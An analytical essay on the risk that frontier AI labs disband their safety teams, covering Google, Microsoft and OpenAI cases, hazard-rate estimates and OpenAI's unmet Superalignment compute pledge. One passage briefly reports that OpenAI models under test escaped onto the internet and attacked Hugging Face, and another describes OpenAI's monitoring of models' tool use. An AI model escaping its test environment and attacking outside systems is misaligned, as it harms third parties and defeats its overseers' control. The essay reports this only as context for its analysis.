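# Weighing the risk that a frontier lab's safety team will be disbanded

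## What it means to disband a safety team

A safety team is a named group inside an AI company, with its own head, whose job is to find or reduce harms from the company's AI. The term includes what some firms have called ethics or responsible-AI teams. Some of these teams test models for dangerous abilities before release. Others write the rules for how a model should behave, or do long-range research on keeping future systems under human control. About 200 people did this kind of work at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in the spring of 2026, according to Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee on OpenAI's board (The Verge, *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, 2026).

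A company can want a safety team for selfish reasons as well as good ones. A team that catches a problem before launch saves the company a scandal, and executives can point to the team when regulators or job candidates ask about risk. But the team also has to tell colleagues "no" or "slow down" in organizations that often do not want to hear it, as Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* observed. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all set up safety teams and later broken them up or lost the people who led them. A researcher considering a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable general AI models) therefore has to estimate how likely this is to happen again, and the estimate depends on what counts as losing a team.

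### The team, the function and the agenda

Disbanding a safety team means ending it as a unit with its own head and plan of work, whatever happens to its staff. The work can continue, because a safety function, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, is a task that other people can take over immediately. Kolter said that other teams now do some of the research once done by Superalignment and AGI Readiness, two teams that OpenAI dissolved.

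A research agenda is the set of questions that a researcher or team plans to pursue over several years, and it can leave the company with the researcher. When Miles Brundage, the head of AGI Readiness, resigned, the stated reason was that he wanted more independence and freedom to publish, according to Business Insider. Sometimes a team keeps its name after losing its agenda.

Much of the argument about disbanding arises because people mean different things by it. When a company replies that safety work continues, it usually means the functions continue, and it may well be right. But someone who joined to spend five years on one problem cares about the agenda, and a company can drop that problem while keeping every function running.

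A safety team can be lost or weakened in four ways. In a closure, the company ends the team and lays off the staff. In a dispersal, it ends the team and moves the staff to other teams. In attrition, resignations and dismissals gradually empty a team that still exists on paper. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, described something like this to Fortune (2024) that August. He said that of about 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), only about 16 remained, and added, "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up." This is one former employee's count, and it covers the whole company rather than one team. In a loss of independence, the team keeps its staff but the company puts it under a head of research or product. Strictly speaking, only closure and dispersal are disbanding. Attrition and loss of independence leave the team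 on the organization chart, so a company can deny them more easily and an outsider has more trouble dating them.

### The main cases

OpenAI accounts for four of the six best-known cases. It dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 (Daily Maverick, 2024). That October it dissolved its AGI Readiness team, and its chief economist took over part of that team's work (Fortune, 2024).

| Team | Start | End | Size | What happened to the staff | Company's stated reason |
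|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ethical AI | About 2017 | Did not formally end; new leadership in February 2021 | Unknown | Both leaders forced out, others resigned, the rest stayed | Gebru resigned; Mitchell broke conduct and security rules |
| Microsoft ethics and society | By 2020 | March 2023 | About 30 in 2020, about 7 from October 2022 | Most moved in October 2022, the rest laid off | Work "evolving" into product teams |
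| OpenAI Superalignment | July 2023 | May 2024 | Unknown | Both leaders resigned, others moved | Closer integration with research |
| OpenAI AGI Readiness | Unknown | October 2024 | Unknown | Head resigned, others moved | None reported |
| OpenAI Mission Alignment | September 2024 | By February 2026 | 7 | All moved | Routine reorganization |
| OpenAI Preparedness | Late 2023 | July 2026, which OpenAI disputes | Unknown | Head moved, others stayed at the company | Closer integration; OpenAI denies disbanding it |

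Only Microsoft is known to have laid off a team's remaining staff as a group. Usually, people lose their team but keep their jobs, so a count of layoffs would miss most of what a safety researcher has reason to worry about.

### Where the definitions strain

Google's Ethical AI team continued after losing both of its leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. In late 2020, managers asked Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru set conditions for staying and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google would not meet them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her, and Platformer also describes it as a firing; on either account, Google set the date. In February 2021, Google also fired Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out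 of the company. It put the team under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering who took charge of all responsible-AI research.

Google's team is best described as having lost its leaders and then some of its independence. Google did not close the team or disperse its members. But a junior researcher who had joined to work on Gebru and Mitchell's questions lost nearly as much as if Google had abolished the team, so a definition based only on the organization chart will understate the harm.

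Microsoft's case has the opposite difficulty, because its ethics and society team ended twice. The team had roughly 30 engineers, designers and philosophers at its peak in 2020, and a reorganization in October 2022 left roughly seven. John Montgomery, the corporate vice president who announced the cut, told staff, "It's not that it's going away — it's that it's evolving." Those who stayed said they were too few to carry out their plans. In March 2023 Montgomery told them in an online meeting that Microsoft was eliminating the team, as part of layoffs that affected 10,000 employees. Microsoft therefore dispersed the team before formally closing it, and most of the staff were already gone from the team while Montgomery was still denying that it would end.

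OpenAI clearly disbanded its Mission Alignment team, but the team may not have been a safety team. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 25 September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead it, and by February 2026 the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, confirmed the change with OpenAI and described the team as working to make AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", though that wording seems to describe a different OpenAI team. OpenAI itself described Mission Alignment as a support unit that explained the company's mission to employees and the public, as quoted in dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*. If that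 is accurate, Mission Alignment was only marginally a safety team. Although OpenAI clearly dispersed the team, this is a weak example of a company giving up safety research, so it is worth counting cases both with and without it.

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. The Wired reporter Maxwell Zeff, who saw the memo, also learned that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and that Saachi Jain would fill the post temporarily and report to Glaese. Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had put safety under a research lead once before in the previous two years. The teams still existed, but they had lost independence because the executive who set their priorities now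 answered for research as well. How much that matters depends on the executive. Glaese had already worked on safety as head of alignment, the work of making models behave as intended.

### The Preparedness dispute

OpenAI's Preparedness team is the hardest and most recent case. Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* reported that Aleksander Mądry set up the team in 2023 to test models for "catastrophic risks" before release. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its responsibilities, such as biological and cyber risk, among senior staff in existing teams. On 18 August OpenAI told The Next Web, for *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and other outlets: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity,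 for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain as head of safety.

Much of this is undisputed. Different people lead the work on different risks, and they report to Jain. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from its rival Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, has moved to a narrower job on AI systems that improve themselves. The work continues, and nobody seems to have been laid off. To that extent, the disagreement over whether to call what remains "the Preparedness team" is about wording.

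Some of the facts are also in dispute. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget first repeated the Financial Times' account, then apologized for inaccurate information and wrote that, as it understood matters, Scandinaro's move was the only change to the team. If so, the specialists still work as one group, and the team was not broken up in July. According to the Financial Times, they are now in separate teams that also have other work. As of 18 August, the newspaper had not withdrawn its report. An outsider cannot tell which account is true without knowing which teams the specialists are in and who plans their work.

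Under the definition of disbanding, a safety team needs its own head and a common plan to count as a unit. OpenAI named nobody as head of Preparedness in its statement, and Jain runs safety as a whole. So even by OpenAI's account the team no longer has its own head, and it is unclear whether it still has a common plan. "Probably dispersed" seems a fair label, though there is considerable doubt.

OpenAI's preparedness team has also gone without a head before and later gained a new one. In April 2025 the newsletter Obsolete reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Mądry's successor, had stepped down, and an OpenAI spokesperson said at the time that preparedness work was spread across multiple teams. Anyone who had declared the team disbanded then would have had to retract that, since OpenAI hired Scandinaro to lead it ten months later and Kolter listed it among the company's safety groups in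 May 2026.

### The case for spreading safety staff

Companies that disperse a safety team rarely say that safety matters less. They say that the work does more good inside the teams that build the models. Montgomery told the Microsoft staff that the company was "putting more of the energy within the individual product teams". Chen told Wired that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the August arrangement as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", in words that Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

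1. The choices that settle how risky a model is get made while people are building it, and quickly.
2. A separate team hears of those choices late and can only advise, so its warnings go into a file.
3. Safety staff who move into the building teams keep doing safety work there, with enough time and standing to change what their colleagues do.
4. No important part of the work needs a team of its own.

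The important choices clearly come early and fast. Chen wrote in the memo that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them sooner, which had made coordination on safety harder. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that shows how closely some safety work now has to be integrated with research. Automated detectors watch the strongest models whenever they use tools during training and testing. A serious alert pages the safety, security and research teams together, and they are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use to run. A detached advisory group probably could not operate such a system.

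There is also decent evidence that companies can ignore a separate team. Before Microsoft launched Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from text prompts, its ethics and society team warned in a memo that anyone could copy a living artist's style by typing the artist's name. The team proposed blocking such names. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking them; Microsoft says it modified the tool to address the memo's concerns. Having a dedicated team also did not prevent a recent incident at OpenAI, which disclosed in July 2026 that models under test had escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI still had a head of Preparedness that month, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. It is unknown whether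 the Preparedness team had any say over the security of the test environment.

The claim that relocated staff will go on doing safety work, with enough authority to influence decisions, is much weaker. In the recording of the October 2022 meeting, Montgomery gave a different reason for moving people, which was "very very high" pressure from Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer to get OpenAI's newest models into customers' hands. A lone safety specialist in a product team works for a manager under that pressure and has no colleagues doing the same work. If leadership did not act on a memo from a whole team, there is little reason to expect it to act on an objection from one member of a launch group. Microsoft defended itself by saying that, over six years, it had increased the number of people in its product teams and its Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for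 its AI principles, but people can be accountable for a principle and still spend very little time on it.

Microsoft staff gave a fairly specific account of what needed a team of its own. The Office of Responsible AI, which survived the layoffs, wrote the company's principles. Product teams would read them and say "I don't know how this applies", one former employee recalled, and the ethics and society team's job was to show them, and to make rules where none existed. The team built a role-playing game, Judgment Call, to help designers imagine what harm a product might do, and shortly before it was closed it was examining the risks of putting OpenAI's technology into products across the company. Another employee said that the closure left a gap in the "holistic design" of AI products. These people were describing the value of jobs that they or their friends had just lost, and nobody has measured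 whether Microsoft's products got worse. Still, their account weakens the company's argument for integration, because the team already worked alongside product designers and closing it removed some of the integration Microsoft had.

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 looks at first like the best evidence on the other side. On 7 August, about a week after the reported break-up, the company said it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Critical is the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards that different abilities require. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.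 Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had previously slowed one of its own models over cyber risk. Later that month, OpenAI said its largest planned training run was on hold. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), which also confirmed the Critical rating. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, the date of its *Safety overview* (2026).

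The safety work therefore continued, whatever happened to the team. Somebody measured the model against the threshold, and the company accepted a delay of some weeks while it was preparing to go public. That counts against the view that a lab without a strong central safety team will approve its models without scrutiny.

The August slowdown is weaker evidence for dispersing a safety team than it looks. If OpenAI is right that it never disbanded Preparedness, the slowdown happened with the team in place and doesn't show how a lab behaves without one. To cite it as proof that spreading the work is safe, the company would have to concede the Financial Times' main point. OpenAI also hasn't said who made the decision. It may not have been the Preparedness team's to make, whether or not the team was intact, because by April 2025 the company had given such judgments to an internal committee, the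 Safety Advisory Group, as Obsolete reported. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired that committee at the time, left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

The circumstances also unusually favored caution. OpenAI had just had an embarrassing public failure, and outside experts were asking in Fortune (2026) whether its models had already crossed the Critical threshold. A dedicated team had helped to build the tests and thresholds over more than two years, and a week is too short for that work to lose its value. A similar decision in a quiet year, after the people who wrote the tests have moved on, would be much stronger evidence that the work can be done without the team.

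## How likely disbanding is and what it costs a researcher

A researcher with an offer from a frontier lab's safety team can estimate the chance that the team will still exist in two years. The usual method uses a hazard rate, which here means the chance per year that a company disbands an existing team. The estimated rate is the number of teams that ended divided by the total time all the teams existed, in team-years. If the rate *h* stays constant, the chance that a team lasts *t* years is e^(−*ht*).

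### Estimating the hazard rate

Three OpenAI teams have reasonably clear start and end dates. Superalignment lasted about 10 months and Mission Alignment about 16. Preparedness lasted about 33 months, if it ended at all, counting from October 2023, when OpenAI (2023) described its plans for a Preparedness Framework. Treating Preparedness as ended gives three endings in 4.9 team-years, or 0.61 per team-year. At that rate, a new team has a 30% chance of lasting two years.

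This estimate is much too pessimistic because it uses only teams that ended. A surviving team adds years to the total without adding an ending, so leaving survivors out always raises the estimated rate. If the surviving teams had existed for a combined 20 years, which is a guess, the rate would fall to 3 ÷ 24.9, or 0.12 a year, and a team's chance of lasting two years would rise to 79%.

The teams' real ages add up to slightly more than that guess. Google DeepMind's team is the oldest and already existed in late 2016, when three researchers joined what Business Insider called the company's AI safety group. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes its successor, the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, as the company's main group working on technical approaches to existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

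Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, written for the British government's AI summit in autumn 2023, names Alignment, Interpretability and Societal Impacts teams, and Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page still listed all three in July 2026. Societal Impacts dates from about 2021, according to The Verge's *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (2025). The start of the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, is less certain. Its head, Logan Graham (2025), dated his job from November 2022 in a CV for a congressional committee, but Anthropic wrote a year after that date that the group's leader was still launching it, so the later date is safer. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 named a Safety Systems team, which still existed in July 2026.

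These six teams had existed for a total of 25 team-years by July 2026, counting each from the first date at which it clearly existed. The table shows the resulting estimate and how much it changes when the list of teams changes.

| Teams in the calculation | Endings | Team-years | Rate per year | Chance of lasting two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the three that ended | 3 | 4.9 | 0.61 | 30% |
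| Those three and the six survivors | 3 | 29.9 | 0.10 | 82% |
| The same, without Mission Alignment | 2 | 28.6 | 0.07 | 87% |
| The same, with Preparedness as a survivor | 1 | 28.6 | 0.03 | 93% |
| All nine, plus Microsoft's ethics team and AGI Readiness | 5 | About 33 | 0.15 | 74% |
| OpenAI's four dated teams | 3 | 7.5 | 0.40 | 45% |

Three endings are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A standard 95% interval for three events in 29.9 team-years runs from 0.02 to 0.29 a year, which puts a team's chance of surviving two years between 56% and 96%. That range also assumes that every team at every lab faces the same risk, which is almost certainly false. All three endings happened at OpenAI. The DeepMind and Anthropic teams had none in 22.4 team-years, though a record that short is still compatible with a rate of up to about 0.13 a year. Anyone choosing between labs should probably give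 each company's own history more weight than the pooled rate, even though that history is limited.

Counting surviving teams also introduces a selection error, because newspapers report when a team ends in a public quarrel, but a team that quietly merges into another may leave no trace. For instance, it is unclear what became of the Assurance team that Anthropic also named in 2023, and one unnoticed ending like that would raise the pooled rate to about 0.13. Deciding what counts as the same team is also a matter of judgement. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, wrote that their group had "evolved into" its current form. Under a strict definition, it could count as a new team from 2024, which would cut the estimated chance of surviving two years from 82% to 76%.

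There are also too few cases to show whether the risk falls as a team gets older. OpenAI's Superalignment and Mission Alignment teams both ended within a year and a half, while DeepMind's team is nearly ten years old. New teams may well be more fragile, but the pattern would look the same if OpenAI reorganized more often than its rivals.

### Comparison with other teams

Technology companies reorganize teams of all kinds, so a high hazard rate doesn't necessarily mean that executives have singled out safety. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), the most relevant academic study, draws on interviews with 25 people, 21 of whom worked mainly on ethics or responsible AI and four of whom were machine-learning staff without that focus. Several complained of constant "reorgs". A doctoral student whom the paper calls James had three bosses during a three-month internship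 and couldn't get the institutional knowledge that would have kept him from repeating old projects. He blamed a belief that managers can run "constant A/B tests on your personnel", as engineers do with two versions of a web page.

The study doesn't show whether ethics teams are reorganized more often than other teams, because it has no comparison group and gives no rate. Some interviewees said reorganizations also strained product teams. The researchers approached more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, and it is hard to guess which way their absence biases the answers.

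The study explains fairly well why a reorganization hurts safety staff more than other staff. Most of the ethics workers had no authority to change a product, so they got results by knowing who would listen. One would find out who had influence on a team before deciding whom to involve. A product team with a new boss still has a launch date and targets that the whole company recognizes, but an ethics worker whose contacts have all moved has to start again, often with people who don't know that the ethics team exists. Of six product managers at large firms who answered a separate query from the researchers, only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. Companies could therefore reorganize safety teams as often as other teams and still do them more damage.

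Jobs and projects at OpenAI, at least, seem to be insecure across the company. Twelve executives had left in 2026 by the time The Next Web wrote about Preparedness in August, and the chief revenue officer was leaving after eight months. The company had also shut down Sora, its video app. Scandinaro's roughly five months in charge of Preparedness look less unusual against that background. There seems to be no published figure for how often technology firms break up ordinary teams, so whether safety teams fare worse than average is still unknown.

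Some reorganizations leave a team better off. In March 2026, Anthropic moved its Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts team and economics researchers into a new institute under co-founder Jack Clark, and said it was expanding all three.

### What a researcher loses

Reorganization risk is the chance that a team is disbanded or loses its independence, multiplied by what its members would lose. The loss has five parts: the job itself, resources such as staff and compute (the processing power needed to train and study AI models), the research agenda, influence over the company's decisions, and freedom to speak, which includes freedom to publish. The typical pattern is roughly this:

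| | Job | Resources | Agenda | Influence | Freedom to speak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | Lost | Lost | Lost, unless it can move | Lost | Depends on exit terms |
| Dispersal | Kept | Pass to the new team | Up to a new manager | Usually falls | Falls without a head to back objections |
| Attrition | Kept | Shrink with the team | Survives on paper | Falls as senior people leave | Falls as allies leave |
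| Loss of independence | Kept | Kept, under another executive | Open to change from above | Could go either way | Depends on the new executive |

The cost to a researcher varies most when a team is dispersed. Kokotajlo said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that some of the people who remained after Superalignment was dissolved had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. They kept their jobs and much of their agenda. Scandinaro no longer runs a team, though some people would consider self-improving AI the more important problem.

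The hazard rate leaves out attrition, which may be the larger risk. If Kokotajlo's count for 2024 is right (about 30 AGI safety staff, down to 16), each of them had only a slightly better than even chance of still being at OpenAI in August. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, but Goldman gave the count some support by naming ten of the people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. OpenAI replied that it was "proud of our track record" on capable and safe systems and welcomed rigorous debate about risk, but it gave no figure of its own. Kolter's figure of about 200 in 2026 doesn't show whether OpenAI replaced the AGI safety staff it lost, because it covers safety work of every kind.

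A researcher can also lose the freedom to speak while the team is intact. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. An ethics worker called Dave told Ali and colleagues in an interview that he left a company because he expected to become its whistleblower if something went wrong, and saw no protection for himself if that happened.

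The agenda is the least secure of the five, because a healthy team may drop it for good reasons. In 2024 DeepMind's interpretability researchers focused on sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. Shah and Farquhar report that the method mostly failed to help with practical tasks, and that the group moved most of its effort elsewhere. The wider team also used to avoid work on current Gemini models, Google's main AI products, and now does a good deal of it. Neither change involved disbanding a team, but a researcher who had joined to spend five years on sparse autoencoders would have needed a new plan within two years.

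### Whether the risk is a reason not to join

The argument against joining is roughly that research takes years and the lab may disband the team before the work produces useful results, so a researcher would do better somewhere more stable. The strength of this argument depends on how much more a researcher can do inside the lab than elsewhere while the team lasts.

At the pooled rate of 0.10, someone who plans to spend five years with a team can expect about 3.9 years before the team ends or the plan is complete. At OpenAI's rate of 0.40, the figure is about 2.2. Even under the pessimistic assumptions that everything after the team ends is worthless and the alternative job is perfectly secure, joining is better if a year inside is worth more than about 1.3 years outside at the pooled rate, or 2.3 at OpenAI's.

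For some work, a year inside a lab is easily worth 1.3 years outside. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, lists stronger models, more compute and better collaborators as advantages of being inside. Rohin Shah, who leads the DeepMind team, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that working out what safety research to do is a smaller problem than getting it implemented within a company's competing constraints. His team helped to put probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse, into Google's products. This required changes to many parts of Google's systems that no outside group could have made. The risk of disbanding hardly matters for this kind of work, because it can't be done outside. For theory, or for experiments on models that anyone can download, a year inside may well be worth less than 1.3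 years outside, and then even a modest hazard rate counts against joining.

The calculation also treats the time after the team ends as wasted, which is usually too harsh. Kokotajlo stayed at OpenAI for about two years and said he had learned useful things and "probably made a positive difference". His only regret was not leaving sooner. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* notes that he went on to found the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and that Jade Leung, once OpenAI's governance lead, became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. These are hand-picked successes from a page meant to persuade lab employees to use their position while they have it, but they show that two years at a lab can be very valuable even if the team doesn't survive.

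Some of the value of being inside a lab doesn't depend on having a team. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) argues that at an AI company that takes little care, ten thoughtful staff with a minimal budget could still substantially reduce the risk the company poses, particularly if outsiders prepare research for them to use. If he is right, much of the case for joining still holds even if the team is dispersed. The budget is the weak point, since the ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed were already short of time and money.

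The best argument on the other side is that dispersal can change a researcher's job. 80,000 Hours thinks that roles aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk are often very good, but that most other jobs at these companies mainly speed up the development of dangerous systems, and it recommends avoiding those jobs unless one really trusts the company. A safety researcher who moves to a product team may gradually end up doing that other kind of work without choosing to. High pay and colleagues who believe in their work make it harder to leave. 80,000 Hours advises readers to watch for changes in their role, and has heard of companies steering applicants for safety jobs towards other work before they had started.

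Rogero (2025), in *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, doesn't expect one more researcher to improve a lab's poor odds of controlling an AI smarter than people. If he is right, nobody should join, whatever the hazard rate. He also warns that a binding agreement might keep any important discovery inside the company. That would make disbanding worse, because the researcher could lose the results along with the team.

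There are some reasons to discount the advice from 80,000 Hours and some to trust it. The longer guide had its last major update in August 2024, after Superalignment ended but before the later changes at OpenAI. It also discloses that a co-founder of the charity's largest funder is married to Anthropic's president. But its recommendation is "it's complicated", and it names many alternatives, including government institutes, universities and nonprofit research groups such as METR and Redwood Research.

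Those alternatives have risks too. A tenured professor has job security and great freedom to speak, but usually far less compute. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, DeepMind was already attracting people interested in AI alignment in the early 2010s by offering more resources and research time than universities could. A nonprofit that depends on one large donor is in much the same position as a safety team that depends on one executive, and its grants expire. There seems to be no published closure rate for AI safety nonprofits to compare with the figures for labs, but a group funded by two-year grants would need an 82% chance of renewal each time to match the pooled estimate.

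## What a lab's promises to a safety team are worth

A lab can reassure the people it wants to hire by promising a safety team resources in advance. The promise helps a researcher only if it is a credible commitment, meaning one specific enough to check and costly enough to break that others can rely on it. Four tests cover most of what matters:

1. The lab states a quantity that somebody can measure.
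2. There is a schedule, so people can tell when the lab has fallen behind.
3. Someone other than the executives who made the promise can enforce it.
4. The lab loses something if it breaks the promise.

### OpenAI's promise to Superalignment

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike wrote on Twitter that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

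How small or large it was depended on the reading. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited a person familiar with the team who said that OpenAI never gave it clear metrics for calculating the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and the bulk in the fourth year. Suppose that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units of compute a year. The three readings then give very different budgets:

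| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Due by mid-May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | About 17 |
| 5% each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | About 4 |
| Mostly in the fourth year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | About 1 |

The promised compute would also have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's total, because the company promised 20% of what it had secured "to date", which excluded any chips it acquired later. If its total compute had doubled every year, the share would have fallen from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth.

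OpenAI was also vague about who would receive the compute. It pledged the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and added that it expected many teams to contribute, though Kahn and the law professor Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, both described the 20% as a commitment to the Superalignment team. OpenAI called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet", which implies that the team would get a large share but doesn't specify how much.

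The promise partly passes the first test, because OpenAI gave a percentage but didn't publish the total it applied to. It fails the second, because four years without milestones lets a lab postpone everything. OpenAI also named nobody to enforce the promise and set no penalty for breaking it.

### How much compute the team received

About half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its budget came from the company's ordinary allocation, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but executives routinely refused Superalignment's requests. The sources said Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI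 did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

The team still produced research, including experiments published in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. One source said the shortage blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

Two years later, in 2026, The New Yorker reported that the team had received 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. The summary doesn't give the base for that percentage. If it was the compute of July 2023, the team got about what the third reading required. If it was a total that had since doubled, 1–2% would be 2 to 4 units in the table, fairly close to the 5% reading. The sources may be right that OpenAI gave the team far too little compute, but OpenAI could still argue that it hadn't broken its promise, because the four years don't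 end until July 2027 and alignment work by any team could count towards the total.

Court testimony has added little on this point. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported that a California jury rejected Musk's claim that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. Musk said he would appeal the spring 2026 verdict. The judge had told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* recounts Sutskever's testimony that Superalignment had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", but press accounts of the trial seem to contain no figure for the team's compute.

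### The loss of the sponsor

Kahn's sources gave different accounts of when the team's compute shortage began. Five said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then reinstated him within days. One said the shortage had been a problem from the start. These accounts could both be true if the team was always short of compute and the shortage later got worse.

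If the five are right, the team's budget depended mainly on an internal sponsor, a senior person whose standing in the company secures a team's resources. A recruit weighing a similar offer could then learn a lot by asking how secure that person's position is. If the sixth is right, even a co-founder with a board seat couldn't get the company to deliver, so the sponsor's standing is a poor guide.

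Sutskever was that sponsor. He voted to fire Altman and told him the news, then publicly regretted it when the staff rebelled. After Altman returned, Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, though he didn't formally leave the company until May 2024. The sources said that he had no part in directing the team after November and that nobody else on it had the influence to win arguments over compute.

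His position had probably been fragile for longer than his team knew. According to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he testified in May 2026 that he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", and he had previously described a 52-page document on Altman's conduct. If the year in the headline ended with Altman's firing, Sutskever was already collecting evidence against Altman when OpenAI announced Superalignment. A new recruit in July 2023 would have seen a co-founder in charge and could not have known what he was doing.

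Leike resigned within days of Sutskever's departure. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 people left on the Superalignment team that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them, so this case counts as a dispersal.

Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes him as saying that he had also disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time". Altman and Greg Brockman replied that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models under development and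 less theoretical work on future ones.

That is a defensible research strategy. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw a possible benefit in moving the researchers into the main research group but granted that critics had good reason to be skeptical. But a researcher would want a compute promise to guard against a change of strategy ten months into a four-year plan, and the passages Kahn quotes from the reply don't mention compute.

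Salib drew a harsher conclusion, arguing that OpenAI had meant the pledge as evidence that it took the danger seriously, and that the resignations were evidence that it no longer did. He reasoned that Leike and Sutskever had little selfish reason to quit, because they could easily have moved to prestigious work on making AI more capable. This is fairly persuasive about Leike, who gave up a good position and said why. Sutskever's exit is much weaker evidence, because he had tried to remove the chief executive and failed. He also said on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", although departing staff at the time had a financial reason not to criticize the company.

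### The exit terms

OpenAI required departing employees to sign a separation agreement with a strict promise not to criticize the company. Anyone who broke that promise could lose vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned. According to Kahn, employees could also lose their equity for acknowledging that the clause existed, and OpenAI told staff they would lose it if they refused to sign.

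These terms weakened every other promise that OpenAI made to its staff. It was mostly Superalignment's members who knew how much compute the team had received, and they stood to lose a great deal of money by disclosing it. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs, their equity or both. When no one can formally enforce a promise, bad publicity is the main penalty for breaking it, and a lab that can buy silence avoids most of that penalty.

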